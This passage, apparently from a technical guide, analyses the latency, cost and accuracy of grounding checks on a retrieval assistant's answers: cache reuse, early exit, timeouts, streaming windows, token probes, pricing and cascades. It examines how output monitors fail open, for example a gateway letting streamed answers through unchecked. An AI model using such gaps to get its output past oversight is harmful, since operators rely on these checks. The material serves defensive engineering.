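The model that wrote the answer has already read the source. For each token, it stored intermediate results called keys and values, and later tokens use this KV cache so that the model doesn't have to process the source again. If the same model also acts as the judge, it can start from the cache and read only the checking instruction. This removes almost all of the reading time, as shown in the third column of the earlier table.

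Cache reuse requires the text to be identical from the first token. vLLM identifies each cache block by its tokens and all the tokens before it, so a judge prompt that opens with "Check the following answer" matches nothing in the cache. To reuse the cache, the operator needs to repeat the original prompt and answer exactly and put the checking instruction at the end.

Specialising the model for checking normally prevents this reuse. LoRA, a common method, adds a small set of trained weights to a general model, but these weights change the keys and values computed for every token, so the general model's cache can't be used. *Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025) applies the added weights only from the checking instruction onwards, so the checker can use the general model's stored keys and values unchanged for everything before it.

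In their test, the general model wrote a 256-token answer and an adapted version then wrote a 16-token evaluation. The evaluation ran up to 35 times faster than with ordinary LoRA, and accuracy on their other benchmarks was about the same. Their cost formulas suggest that long sources benefit most because the attention work before the first token of the verdict grows with C × N instead of (C + N)², where C is the number of cached tokens and N is the number of new ones. For 8,400 cached tokens and a 50-token instruction, that is about 170 times less work. The overall gain is smaller, partly because writing the verdict takes as long as before.

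*Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) implements the method in the vLLM serving software, where reuse also works in the other direction. If an adapted model screens the question and source first, the general model can reuse that cache when it writes the answer.

The drawback is that a model, or a close variant of it, judges its own answers. According to vLLM, LLM judges have a known bias toward text in their own style. The operator must also control the server, which a company renting a model through an API usually doesn't.

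*LatentAudit* (2026) also does without the written verdict. It averages the model's hidden states over the answer and measures how far the result lies from a numerical representation of the evidence. This adds 0.77 ms, because the hidden states were already computed when the model generated the answer. It reaches an AUROC of 0.942 on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. One dataset is weak evidence of how it would perform on contracts or support tickets, especially since other detectors based on hidden states transferred poorly between tasks.

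### Early exit

An encoder can also save time by stopping before its last layer. In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu and colleagues attached small classifiers to three intermediate layers of their 22-layer detector and trained them to reproduce the full model's labels.

| Stop after layer | F1 for whole answers | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 (full model) | 95.5% | 1.0× |
| 16 | 92.8% | 1.4× |
| 11 | 81.2% | 2.0× |
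| 6 | 48.2% | 3.3× to 3.9× |

Exiting at layer 16 lowers F1 only slightly, but a check that exits at layer 6 is useless for blocking. The F1 figures come from a validation set, and the full model scored only 77.0% on RAGTruth, so the table is better evidence of how much accuracy an early exit loses than of what accuracy to expect.

Stopping at layer 16 saves the assistant a trivial amount of time, shortening a 16K-token check from about 36 to 27 ms and a 24K-token check from 67 to 48 ms. The main benefit is that each GPU can handle about a third more requests. Liu and colleagues' timings for layer 16 show a speed-up of 1.3 to 1.4 times at every length, although they write that the speed-up grows with input length. Scores from an earlier layer also need their own threshold, like those from any new detector.

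### Batching

Batching, or processing several requests together, adds almost no latency for short inputs. The same detector takes 16 ms to process eight 512-token inputs in a batch, as long as it takes for one. Batching therefore raises its throughput from 62 inputs a second to 487.

Batching helps less with long inputs because a single request already keeps the GPU busy. Batches of eight raise throughput only from 59 to 92 requests a second at 8K tokens, and from 28 to 31 at 16K. Every request also waits for the whole batch to finish, so a 16K-token request takes about 258 ms instead of 36. The "ms/sample" column in *Fast and Faithful* lists 32 ms for this case, which is the batch's time divided by eight, so it understates the delay users would see.

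Filling a batch also takes time. At one request every 1.8 seconds, the first request in a batch of eight would wait nearly 13 seconds for the last. The assistant should start each check immediately and batch only requests already waiting. A service with hundreds of short checks a second would gain much more from batching.

Shortening the input is riskier. In the routing test, Liu and colleagues cut every prompt to about 512 tokens by keeping the sentences that scored highest for position, rare words and similar features. This raised accuracy in identifying the topic from 53% to 61%, but lowered detection of attempts to bypass a model's safety rules from 71% to 57%. A grounding check would probably lose more accuracy, because it would read only about 6% of the assistant's source.

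### Setting a timeout

A timeout limits how long the software waits for a verdict. As a judge, gpt-4.1-mini has a published median latency of 7.1 seconds and a P95 of 43 seconds, so a 10-second timeout would leave between 5% and 50% of answers unchecked. Fitting a lognormal curve to those two percentiles gives an estimate of about 38%, or 3,800 of the assistant's answers a day.

The check can either fail open, delivering those answers unchecked, or fail closed, withholding them. The table uses the invented check from the start, with 80% recall and 5% false alarms, and assumes that timeouts are equally common for good and bad answers.

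| Answers per day | Bad answers delivered | Good answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| No timeouts | 100 | 475 |
| 5% time out, fail open | 120 | 451 |
| 5% time out, fail closed | 95 | 926 |
| 38% time out, fail open | 252 | 295 |
| 38% time out, fail closed | 62 | 3,905 |

When 5% of checks time out, failing closed withholds nearly twice as many good answers as failing open and stops only 25 more bad ones. When 38% time out, failing open reduces the check's recall from 80% to about 50%, even though the detector is no worse.

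Elkan's cost rule also determines this choice. An unchecked answer has the same 5% chance of being unsupported as any other, so withholding it has the lower expected cost only if a miss costs more than 19 times as much as a false alarm. With the earlier costs, a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm for the IT assistant, which should therefore fail open, and 100 times as much for the drug-dose assistant, which should fail closed. A middle course is to deliver the answer labelled as unchecked.

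### Defaults that fail open or closed

MuleSoft sells a gateway, software that sits between applications and the services they use. The *Azure Content Safety Policy* lets the gateway send answers to Microsoft's safety service, which includes a grounding check. The gateway waits up to five seconds for each call by default, and an operator can set this limit from one to 30 seconds. If a call fails or times out, the user gets an error (HTTP 503) instead of the answer, unless the operator has turned on Fail Open.

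MuleSoft's gateway can send an answer to three Microsoft services in parallel, which check it for harmful content, grounding and copyrighted text. With Fail Open off, a failure in any of them blocks the answer. If each timed out independently in 1% of cases, the operator would lose about 3% of its answers. Whether Fail Open is on or off, the gateway adds a header marking the service as unavailable, so the operator can count the failures. Streamed answers pass through unchecked in either mode.

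OpenAI's guardrail fails open in one documented case, when the judge returns malformed output. It reports "flagged" as false and the confidence as 0.0, with an error message in a separate field. An application that reads only the "flagged" field will treat that answer as clean. On OpenAI's scale, 0.0 means no sign of an unsupported claim. An operator who uses the logs to choose a threshold should therefore filter out entries with an error message first, or failed checks will count among the most confidently supported answers.

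### Why long requests time out most

Timeouts mostly affect long requests. With ten requests at once, the encoder in the routing test took 0.6 seconds at 8K tokens, 1.6 at 16K and 5.4 at 32K. Under that load, a two-second limit would let nearly all of the shorter requests finish and cut off nearly all of those at 32K. If 5% of the assistant's sources were that long, the operator would see a timeout rate of 5% and might accept it, while users with the longest documents got almost no checking.

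Long answers are also more likely to contain an unsupported claim. If every sentence carries the same independent risk and 5% of 15-sentence answers contain such a claim, about 14% of 45-sentence answers do. If 500 of these longer answers timed out each day and the check failed open, users would receive about 71 bad answers instead of the 25 expected at the average rate. For these answers, failing closed becomes worthwhile when a miss is about six times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 19 times.

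HaluGate's design also links errors to delay, because its last step runs once per marked span. The answers with the most apparent errors therefore take longest to check and are the most likely to time out. To avoid losing the results for those answers, the operator can give the last step its own time limit and keep the detector's marks if it runs out. The marked spans would then not be labelled as contradicted or merely unsupported, and some would be false alarms, but the software could still act on them.

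## Checking an answer while it is being streamed

All the delays given so far apply when the user waits for a finished, checked answer. Most chat applications instead stream the answer, showing each token as the model produces it, so the first words appear almost at once. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* distinguishes the time to the first token, which streaming cuts, from the time between tokens, which stays about the same. When an answer is streamed, a check on the finished text comes too late to keep any of it off the screen.

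*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) treats streaming as a series of decisions to release text, none of which can be undone. A monitor can correctly recognise a forbidden pattern and still release the text that completes it. The paper covers fixed rules about pairs of patterns, but a grounding check can fail in the same way. Even a detector with perfect recall on finished answers can't keep unsupported claims from the user if it returns its verdict after the whole answer has been streamed.

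### Hold the answer, hold a window, or show it first

The simplest design does not stream the answer. The software collects all 400 tokens, checks them once, and delivers or blocks the answer. The user sees an empty screen for eight seconds plus the check time c, or about 8.2 seconds with a fast encoder. This delay allows a refusal to replace the whole answer before the user sees any flagged text.

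A second design holds back one piece of the answer, called a window, at a time:

1. The software collects the model's tokens out of sight until it has a full window.
2. The detector compares the window with the source while the model writes the next one.
3. If the window passes, the software releases it to the user.
4. If it fails, the software ends the stream with a message, or has the model rewrite the text from that point.

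The user gets text early and never sees the flagged window, but does see everything before it. If the fifth of eight windows is flagged, half the answer stays on the screen with an error message underneath.

The third design shows the text immediately and checks it in the background. If the check finds a problem, the application withdraws the answer, strikes out a sentence or adds a warning. HTTP, the protocol that carries the answer, sends headers before the text, so a late finding can't go in an ordinary response header. It has to be sent in the stream itself, and the application needs code to act on it.

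The harm a late warning prevents depends on how fast people read. The assistant's 300-word answer arrives in eight seconds but takes 75 seconds to read at four words a second. If an encoder returns its verdict at 8.2 seconds, the reader has read about 33 words, or 11% of the answer. If the check catches 400 bad answers a day and the false claim is equally likely to be anywhere in them, about 44 readers will have reached it before the warning. With a judge that takes seven seconds after the answer finishes, about 80 will have.

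Showing text before it has been checked is less dangerous than it sounds for people who read from the top. People who skim for one figure will find it sooner, possibly before the check has finished. A voice assistant that speaks each sentence as it arrives can't retract what it has already said.

### Choosing the window length

If the model writes r tokens a second and a window has w tokens, the first window is complete after w/r seconds. The check takes another c seconds, so the delay to first text is

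w/r + c.

The assistant writes 50 tokens a second, so a 50-token window causes a delay of one second plus c. But the detector has to compare every window with the source, so eight checks read 64,000 source tokens, compared with 8,000 for one check. The last column of the table assumes 15 sentences of equal length.

| Window (tokens) | First text | Checks per answer | Source tokens read | Sentences cut in two |
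|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 s + c | 16 | 128,000 | 15 |
| 50 | 1 s + c | 8 | 64,000 | 7 |
| 100 | 2 s + c | 4 | 32,000 | 3 |
| 200 | 4 s + c | 2 | 16,000 | 1 |
| 400 (whole answer) | 8 s + c | 1 | 8,000 | 0 |

The formula covers only the first window. If c is shorter than w/r, each check finishes before the next window is ready, and the last text arrives at eight seconds plus c, the same as if the software had held the whole answer. If c is longer and the software checks one window at a time, the checks fall behind, and the last of n windows arrives after w/r + nc.

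The LLM judge from the previous section needs about 1.3 seconds to read the source and give a short verdict. If it checked the answer in 50-token windows, it would release the first text at 2.3 seconds and the last at 11.4, whereas holding the whole answer for a single check would release everything at 9.3. A judge that keeps the source in its KV cache takes about half a second per check, which is fast enough to avoid this delay. An encoder can't reuse the source in this way because it reads in both directions, so new answer text changes the values it computes for the source.

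The extra checks also lengthen the queue. In the assistant's busiest hour, 2,000 answers would produce 16,000 checks, one every 0.225 seconds. An encoder that takes 0.2 seconds per check would be busy 89% of the time, and by the earlier formula the average wait would rise from 12.5 milliseconds to 0.8 seconds. The first text would then appear after about two seconds instead of 1.2. This estimate is approximate because the formula assumes random arrivals, but windows from the same answer arrive at regular intervals.

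False alarms add up over windows, as they do over claims. If errors were independent, a check that wrongly flags 5% of good windows would interrupt 34% of good eight-window answers. It could wrongly flag only about one good window in 156 to keep interruptions at 5%. A threshold chosen on whole answers therefore doesn't carry over to streamed ones, and the operator needs labels for partial answers too.

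### What a window boundary breaks

The software contract from the section on long sources allows either party to leave with 30 days' notice, but not in the first 12 months. If the assistant writes "with 30 months' notice" and a window ends after "30", the text in the first window agrees with the contract. The second window starts with "months' notice", which makes no claim that the detector can test. Both windows pass, and the user reads a false sentence.

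Pronouns can make a window hard to check even when every sentence in it is complete. "It is available at all hours" is true of Premium support but may be false of the standard plan, and a window that starts with "It" doesn't show which one the assistant means. When Obeso and colleagues asked models to judge single sentences from their own long answers, they kept the whole conversation in the prompt because pronouns and statistics can need earlier text to make sense.

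Splitting a list across windows can reverse the apparent meaning of an item. If one window ends with "The warranty does not cover:" and the next contains only "water damage", the detector could treat water damage as covered.

A later sentence can also qualify an earlier one. The assistant might correctly write, "Either party may leave with 30 days' notice. This does not apply in the first 12 months." A detector that sees only the first sentence can justifiably flag it, because that sentence omits an exception in the contract. The held-window design then stops the stream before the second sentence, which states the exception.

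### Overlaps and sentence boundaries

One remedy is to give the detector the end of the previous window along with the new text. With an overlap of 50 tokens, the second check includes all of "with 30 months' notice" and can flag it. The software has already released "with 30", but it can withhold the words that complete the false claim.

A short overlap between windows won't include a pronoun's referent five sentences back, and it saves few tokens compared with sending the whole answer so far. Over eight windows, the assistant's detector reads about 64,750 tokens with a 50-token overlap and 65,800 with the whole answer so far. The difference is only 1.6% because the source makes up nearly all of the input. When the detector receives the whole answer so far, the software should act only on findings in the new text or in the sentence that crosses the boundary. Otherwise, each of the eight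 checks could raise a false alarm about the opening sentences.

The other remedy is to end each window at the end of a sentence. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks for harmful content this way. A buffer collects tokens until a sentence ends. The guard model then reads the question and everything written so far, while the generating model works on the next sentence. The user sees only sentences that have passed the check.

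Yu and colleagues say that this adds no delay after the first sentence. That is true only if the guard finishes before the model completes another sentence, which gives it about half a second on average for the assistant, and less when a sentence is short. Checking every sentence would also take 15 checks and 120,000 source tokens per answer. Checking two sentences at a time, or about 53 tokens, would take about as many checks and source tokens as using 50-token windows, without splitting any sentences.

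On five safety benchmarks, their system caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and raised a false alarm at some point in 7.4% of safe ones. They argue that guards which judge every token are unstable and raise frequent false alarms, but their own comparison doesn't show this very clearly. The token-level guard they tested had an average false-alarm rate of 9.3%. It was slower, catching about 70% of unsafe answers within two sentences.

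Guards built for finished answers can raise many more false alarms on partial ones. On the team's own test set, a guard called WildGuard had an F1 of 95.4% on complete answers, but when it read the same kind of answer sentence by sentence, it wrongly flagged 45% of the safe ones. Grounding checks may well behave differently, because a few words are often enough to identify harmful text but not a wrong date. The operator can test this cheaply by running its detector on the first quarter, half and three quarters of answers that people have labelled as supported.

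Neither remedy handles qualifications that come later in the answer. The software can hold each sentence until the next one is complete and check it with that next sentence as context, so the assistant's first text appears after about 1.1 seconds plus c. This catches an exception in the next sentence, but not one in the closing paragraph. A final check of the whole answer would also catch that exception, but it requires one more reading of the source, and by then it can only clear a provisional warning or add a new one.

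### What the products do with a stream

Amazon's service offers both streaming designs. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the default synchronous mode buffers one or more chunks of the response and scans them before sending them. Asynchronous mode sends each chunk immediately, scans in the background, and blocks later chunks after it finds a problem. AWS says synchronous mode is more accurate because users receive only scanned text. Scanning first reduces how much of a bad answer users see, but it doesn't make the detector any better at recognising one.

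AWS warns that a user may receive an entire irrelevant answer in a stream before the service marks it as irrelevant. The warning applies to the streaming API in general, with no exception for synchronous mode. The service treats a whole response as relevant if any chunk is relevant, so it can't rule a response irrelevant until it has checked the last chunk. Grounding checks don't have this problem in principle, because one unsupported claim is enough to flag an answer, whatever follows it.

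Window sizes vary a lot between products. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* sets a default interval of 50 characters for Bedrock agents, Amazon's framework for assistants that call tools. That is about 12 tokens, or less than half a sentence in the assistant's answers. Each 1,600-character answer would need 32 calls, and the detector would read 256,000 source tokens per answer if every call included the full source.

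Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes a gateway that collects a set number of tokens, 50 in its example, before each call to Amazon's service. By default the policy inspects only the user's input, so an operator who wants to check answers has to change that setting.

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to language models, has separate settings for the window size, the number of tokens carried over from the previous window, and whether the user gets the text before the check. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives the defaults and two alternatives. For the assistant, they work out as follows:

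| Configuration | Window | Carried over | Text before check? | First text | First verdict | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 200 | 50 | Yes | 0 to 4 s | 4 s + c | 2 |
| Low latency | 50 | 20 | Yes | 0 to 1 s | 1 s + c | 8 |
| Safety first | 300 | 75 | No | 6 s + c | 6 s + c | 2 |

The times to first text are given as ranges because NVIDIA's documents disagree. According to *Stream Smarter and Safer*, the user gets each token as the model writes it, while the toolkit fills its buffer in parallel. According to the configuration guide, the toolkit fills the buffer first and then sends the whole window, which would leave the assistant's user with an empty screen for four seconds and still show unchecked text. An operator should measure the time to first text before accepting the default. The safety-first setting keeps flagged text off the screen, but for an answer of this length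 it shows the first words only two seconds sooner than holding back the whole answer.

When a check fails, the toolkit puts an error object into the stream and stops. Under the default settings, the user has already received the offending text, and NVIDIA leaves the application to handle it. The same article says that chunk-by-chunk validation keeps partial outputs from exposing unsafe content, but this is true only if each chunk is checked before it is sent. For hallucination checks, it recommends windows of 200 to 256 tokens and warns that 128 tokens can miss problems that cross a chunk boundary. It gives no measurements, but the advice fits the count of cut sentences above.

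The NeMo toolkit returns an error if an application requests a stream while the streaming setting is off, so an operator can't bypass its output checks by accident. MuleSoft's policy for Microsoft's safety service instead lets streamed answers (responses of the type text/event-stream) through unmoderated. A developer who turns on streaming to make the assistant feel faster therefore also turns off its grounding check, without getting an error. Sending a known false answer through the streaming path would reveal the gap.

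### Scoring tokens as the model writes them

A detector inside the generating model could avoid most of the window calculation. Each token's hidden state already reflects all the text the model has processed, so a probe can score the token immediately. In the formula, w falls to 1 and c to nearly zero.

Obeso and colleagues built such a probe for invented names, dates and citations. They had models write long, fact-dense answers, and then had Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, pick out each entity and label it. Anything it couldn't verify counted as hallucinated. A linear probe takes the hidden state h of a token from a layer about 95% of the way through the model and computes

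p = σ(w·h + b),

where w (here a list of learned weights) and b come from training and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. An entity's score is the highest p among its tokens, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters in the layers below the probe.

On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the LoRA probe reached an AUROC of 0.90 and the linear probe 0.87. Semantic entropy, an older method, reached 0.71. It is far slower because it samples ten alternative continuations at each entity, groups them by meaning and measures how much they disagree. At a 10% false-alarm rate on correct entities, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the hallucinated ones and semantic entropy caught 39%. At that rate, though, an answer with 15 correct entities would have a 79% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent.

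The adapters can degrade the model's general performance. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, training them with no constraint on the model's outputs cut the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 70.9% to 63.4%. Adding a penalty for changes to the model's next-token probabilities raised the score to 71.2% and lowered the probe's AUROC by only 0.004.

Errors in the labels make these figures less reliable. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities, with a margin of error of ten points either way. In a second test, the team planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labelling process found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Wikipedia facts are easy to look up, so the labels on ordinary answers may be less accurate.

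The team also used the scores during generation. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the software stopped the model as soon as any token scored above 0.5 and returned "I don't know" or a similar reply. Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted 76.1% of the questions and got 27.9% of those right. With the probe, it attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% of those right.

Per 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95 (83%), but correct answers also fell, from 212 to 96 (55%). By the same calculation, the other four models in the experiment lost 46% to 71% of their correct answers. Obeso and colleagues call the trade-off impractical for real use. Short answers also make stopping look easy, because the user has seen very little text when the probe fires. In a 400-token answer, the probe might not fire until token 350, when most of the answer is already on the user's screen.

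The more basic problem with using the probe for the assistant is still that it tests entities against world knowledge, not against a supplied source. If the source gives an interest rate of 4.5% and the model writes 5%, the probe may not flag the error, because 5% is an ordinary rate. It might also flag a correctly quoted product name that appears only in the company's private documents.

*DRIFT* (2026) tested a detector on partial answers to multi-step exam questions, without giving it a source. AUROC was only 4.9 points higher on the full answer than on its first 5%, so most of the signal was there before the model had written most of its mistakes. This suggests that the detector mainly recognises questions the model is likely to get wrong. That could help in deciding which answers to check, but it won't find a wrong figure in an otherwise sound answer.

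### Token scores that use the source

Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, do use the retrieved documents. An observer model, like the one that Rathmayr and colleagues used, reads the finished answer twice, once with the documents in front of it and once without. For each answer token i, the method subtracts one hidden state from the other:

Δhᵢ = hᵢ(with documents) − hᵢ(without documents).

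The documents should change a token's hidden state in a consistent way if they support it, and more weakly or less coherently if the model invented it. When a later token relies on a fact that the answer has already taken from the documents, they have little direct effect on it. The method therefore computes a second quantity, which subtracts the changes in earlier answer tokens, weighted by the current token's attention to them. A small classifier turns the original change and this second quantity into a score.

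The last step smooths the scores, because human annotators mark whole phrases while the raw scores jump from token to token. It assumes a 99.3% probability that neighbouring tokens share a label, and finds the most plausible level for each token given all the scores before and after it.

CORTEX as published can't run during generation. Furumai and colleagues describe it as post-hoc, and its smoothing step needs the end of the answer. The raw scores can be computed earlier, because the models in question process each token using only the text before it, and the correction for earlier tokens also uses only preceding text. In principle, an observer could read the source once, keep one cache with it and one without, and process each new token twice, once with each cache. For the assistant, that comes to about 8,800 tokens plus the question, compared with 64,000 source tokens for eight separate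 window checks. Furumai and colleagues did not build or test such a version.

Their results do show roughly what it would lose. On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, the token-level scores with and without smoothing were:

| Observer model | Average precision, raw | Average precision, smoothed | AUROC, raw | AUROC, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.518 | 0.569 | 0.910 | 0.927 |
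| Qwen3-8B | 0.534 | 0.594 | 0.916 | 0.937 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.486 | 0.547 | 0.899 | 0.924 |

Average precision summarises precision across all levels of recall, and is the more informative figure when few tokens are unsupported. Without smoothing, it falls by about a tenth. CORTEX's unsmoothed scores are still higher than the unsmoothed scores of the five other methods in the comparison. The comparison omits LettuceDetect, which came out a year earlier and also marks tokens in answers based on retrieved documents. The claim that CORTEX is the first token-level method designed for this purpose is therefore hard to accept.

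An operator could show the text as it streams, highlight it provisionally using raw scores, and correct the highlights with smoothed scores when the answer ends. Delaying the text by a sentence or two might allow some smoothing before it appears, but that needs testing.

*RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) comes closer to a live check against the source. It attaches a small classifier to the middle layer of the generating model and trains the two together on answers to questions about Wikipedia facts dated after 23 May 2024. The models that wrote the training answers couldn't have learned those facts earlier, so any correct answer had to come from the supplied text. The classifier scores each token without a second reading, using hidden states that the model computed with the source in its prompt.

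With Qwen3-4B, token-level AUROC was 92.7%. Removing the model's ability to generate text and moving the classifier to the last layer raised this to 93.7%, so keeping the detector usable during generation lowered AUROC by one point. The joint training also reduced Llama-2-7B's hallucination rate on the same kind of question from 57% to 13%, partly because the model became better at declining the half of the questions that the supplied text couldn't answer.

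The test behind these numbers was very unlike the assistant's traffic, where an assumed 5% of answers are bad. Another language model produced the test's labels, and one person checked 100 of them. Ridder and colleagues' method requires an operator to fine-tune and host its own model. An operator that rents its model through an API has to check the output in windows or run an observer alongside the model.

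## What checking costs and how to check selectively

Most of the cost of a grounding check comes from reading the source, which the detector has to do whether it checks a finished answer or a stream. An LLM judge for the assistant would read 84 million tokens a day, 80 million from source text and 4 million from answers. The costs below use list prices in US dollars from August and September 2026.

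### Prices by length, by token and by request

AWS charges for the grounding check by length, and its *Amazon Bedrock* price page lists $0.10 per 1,000 text units on both the Classic and Standard tiers. A text unit is up to 1,000 characters, counted across the source, question and answer together. Each check of the assistant's answers uses 34 units, so a day's checks cost $34. Checking a streamed answer in eight windows would cost about eight times as much if each call included the whole source. The service reports the units it processed in a field documented in AWS's *GuardrailUsage*, so an operator can compare its own estimate with the bill.

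Microsoft calls the same unit a "text record" and gives away 5,000 a month, enough to check about 147 of the assistant's answers. Turbo360, a third-party guide to Azure costs, puts the paid rate at $0.38 per 1,000 records. At that rate, checking the assistant's answers would cost $129 a day if the source counts as submitted text, or about $8 if only the answer does.

Google Cloud's *Agent Search pricing* lists the grounding check at $0.00075 per 1,000 "count" without defining "count". If it means requests, 10,000 checks cost less than a cent, which is hard to believe when ranking documents costs $1 per 1,000 requests. If it means characters in the answer, the assistant's checks cost $12 a day, or $252 if the source's characters also count. An operator should run a small test and check the invoice before relying on any of these figures.

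LLM judges are priced per token. The prices in the table are for a 20-token verdict and come from the first of OpenAI's four price lists, which appears to be the standard one.

| Check | Price | Assistant's daily bill |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | $0.10 per 1,000 text units | $34 |
| Microsoft | $0.38 per 1,000 records, according to Turbo360 | $129 |
| Google Cloud | $0.00075 per 1,000 "count" | $12 or $252 |
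| Judge, gpt-6-luna | $0.10 in, $0.50 out per million tokens | $8.50 |
| Judge, gpt-6-sol | $2 in, $10 out | $170 |
| Judge, gpt-6-astra | $10 in, $50 out | $850 |
| Encoder on one rented machine | $1 an hour (assumed) | $24 |

Cost varies a hundredfold between judges, but OpenAI's accuracy test showed no evidence that larger judges are more accurate. Writing 150 tokens of reasons raises each judge's cost by about 9%, while writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning raises it by about 60%.

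If the judge searches a document store, there is also a fee for each search. OpenAI charges $2.50 per 1,000 file searches, so at 10,000 answers a day, one search per answer costs $25 a day, about three times as much as gpt-6-luna's input and output tokens. A separate search for each of 15 claims per answer would cost $375 a day.

These prices go out of date quickly. eWeek's *OpenAI Responds to AI Cost Pressure With Deep GPT-5.6 Price Cuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. That cut would have reduced the assistant's daily bill from $85 to $17, and the model's successor, gpt-6-luna, halves it again. vLLM argues against LLM judges partly because of their cost, which it puts at one to three cents a request for GPT-4. The cost argument no longer holds for gpt-6-luna, at less than a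 tenth of a cent a request.

### Running an encoder

An operator that runs its own detector pays for the machine by the hour, even when it is idle. At 0.2 seconds per check, the assistant's encoder works for 33 minutes a day. The $1 an hour in the table is an assumption. One machine running all day costs less than AWS's $34 if its hourly price is below about $1.42, and less than gpt-6-luna only if its price is below about 35 cents. Keeping a spare machine in case of failure halves both break-even prices, and none of these figures include the engineers' time.

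A self-run LLM judge needs a bigger machine. AWS hosts imported models at $0.05718 per unit per minute and says an 8-billion-parameter Llama model needs two units, which comes to $165 a day. The service shuts an imported model down after five minutes without a request, but an assistant with 10,000 requests a day rarely goes that long without one.

The cost case for using the operator's own hardware gets stronger as volume grows. At 50,000 answers a day, AWS's bill would rise to $170, while one encoder would still be busy only 56% of the time in the peak hour. For an assistant with 10,000 answers a day, cost alone is a weak reason to run an encoder, and better reasons are its speed and keeping documents in-house.

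### What prompt caching saves

Prompt caching is the commercial version of the KV-cache reuse described in the section on latency. The provider charges less when a later request starts with the same text as an earlier one. For the gpt-6 models, OpenAI charges 10% of the normal input price for cached text and 125% for writing text into the cache.

Suppose gpt-6-sol both writes and judges the assistant's answers. Without caching, writing them costs $200 a day and judging them costs $170. With caching, the first reading of the source costs $40 more a day, but the judge's reading costs $16 instead of $160. The total falls from $370 to $266 a day, which is $66 more than writing the answers without caching or a check.

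That is still nearly eight times the uncached bill for gpt-6-luna, which can't use another model's cache. Caching helps most when the operator has decided that the judge must be the same model, or when a judge reads the same source several times for a streamed answer. If every question concerned the same 8,000-token handbook, caching would also cut the gpt-6-luna bill from $8.50 to about $1.30. Retrieval usually prevents this saving because each question brings different chunks in a different order.

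Writing the source into the cache adds 25% to its normal price, and each later read saves 90% of that price. If the operator checks only some answers, caching the source for the judge therefore saves money only when the judge checks more than 0.25/0.90, or 28%, of them. A judge that checks only flagged answers will usually fall below that threshold.

Checks that don't have to finish before delivery can use cheaper rates. AWS halves its token prices for batch jobs on selected models, which suits an operator who logs scores without acting on them.

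### Skipping requests that need no check

vLLM gives a validation accuracy of 96.4% for HaluGate's prompt classifier, the 12 ms step that decides which questions need checking. It also reports that about 35% of production queries are non-factual and that skipping them gives a "72.2% efficiency gain".

The two percentages don't fit together. If a share s of requests skips the check, the classifier takes g milliseconds and the check takes d, the average time per request falls from d to g + (1 − s)d. The fraction saved is

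s − g/d.

If the classifier takes 12 ms (g) and 35% of requests skip the check (s), HaluGate's short example check, which takes 64 ms after the classifier, saves 16% of checking time. A detector that reads 4,000 tokens in 125 ms saves 25%, and one that reads 16,000 tokens in 365 ms saves 32%. The saving approaches 35% as checks get slower, but can't exceed it if the skipped checks would have taken as long as the ones that run.

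Skipping 35% of checks would save 72.2% only if the skipped checks cost at least 4.8 times as much as the others. They are more likely to cost less, because a request for a poem seldom comes with a long source. Measuring throughput doesn't explain the figure either, since removing 35% of equal checks lets the same hardware handle at most 54% more requests. vLLM doesn't show how it calculated the figure. For planning, the maximum saving is 35%, which would cut the assistant's AWS bill from $34 to about $22.

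The gate also prevents some false alarms. At the hypothetical 5% rate, checking 3,500 creative or conversational answers would produce 175 false alarms, and the true rate for poems is probably higher.

But some factual questions go unchecked. If the classifier is wrong equally often in both directions, it skips 3.6% of factual questions. If all 500 bad answers are to factual questions, 18 would bypass the check and the number caught would fall from 400 to about 386. But a single accuracy figure doesn't show how the errors are split. If half the validation set is factual questions, 96.4% accuracy could also mean that the classifier skips 7.2% of them and makes no other mistakes.

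Real requests may also be harder to sort than the validation data. vLLM trained the classifier on sets such as TriviaQA for factual questions and WritingPrompts for creative ones, and a model can learn to tell those apart by style. "Write a friendly email telling the customer when she can leave her contract" is a writing task, but the email would include a date that could be wrong. An operator can lower the classifier's threshold from its default of 0.6 to send more borderline requests to the check, and should label a few hundred skipped requests to see which ones needed checking.

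### Two checks in sequence

A cascade runs a cheap check on every answer and a costlier one on some of them. If the cheap check costs c₁ per answer, the costly one c₂, and a share q goes on to the costly check, the expected cost is

c₁ + q·c₂.

A cascade runs a cheaper check on every answer and sends a fraction q of them on to the costly check. It costs less than running the costly check on everything when q is below 1 − c₁/c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the costs per answer of the first and second checks. With gpt-6-luna followed by gpt-6-sol, the cascade is cheaper as long as fewer than 95% of answers go on to gpt-6-sol.

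Which answers go on matters more than the price. In one design, the costly check has to confirm every flag before the software acts. An unsupported answer is then caught only if both checks flag it, so if their errors are independent, the recall of the cascade is the product of the two recalls. Its false-alarm rate is likewise the product of the two false-alarm rates:

R = R₁R₂ and F = F₁F₂.

In another design, the software acts immediately on very low scores, passes very high ones, and escalates only the uncertain scores in between. The table compares the two designs, using the invented scores from earlier sections for the cheap check. The costly check's 90% recall and 10% false-alarm rate are also invented. The costs are those of gpt-6-luna and gpt-6-sol.

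| Design | Answers escalated | Caught | False alarms | Precision | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check alone, flag below 0.7 | 0 | 400 | 475 | 46% | $9 |
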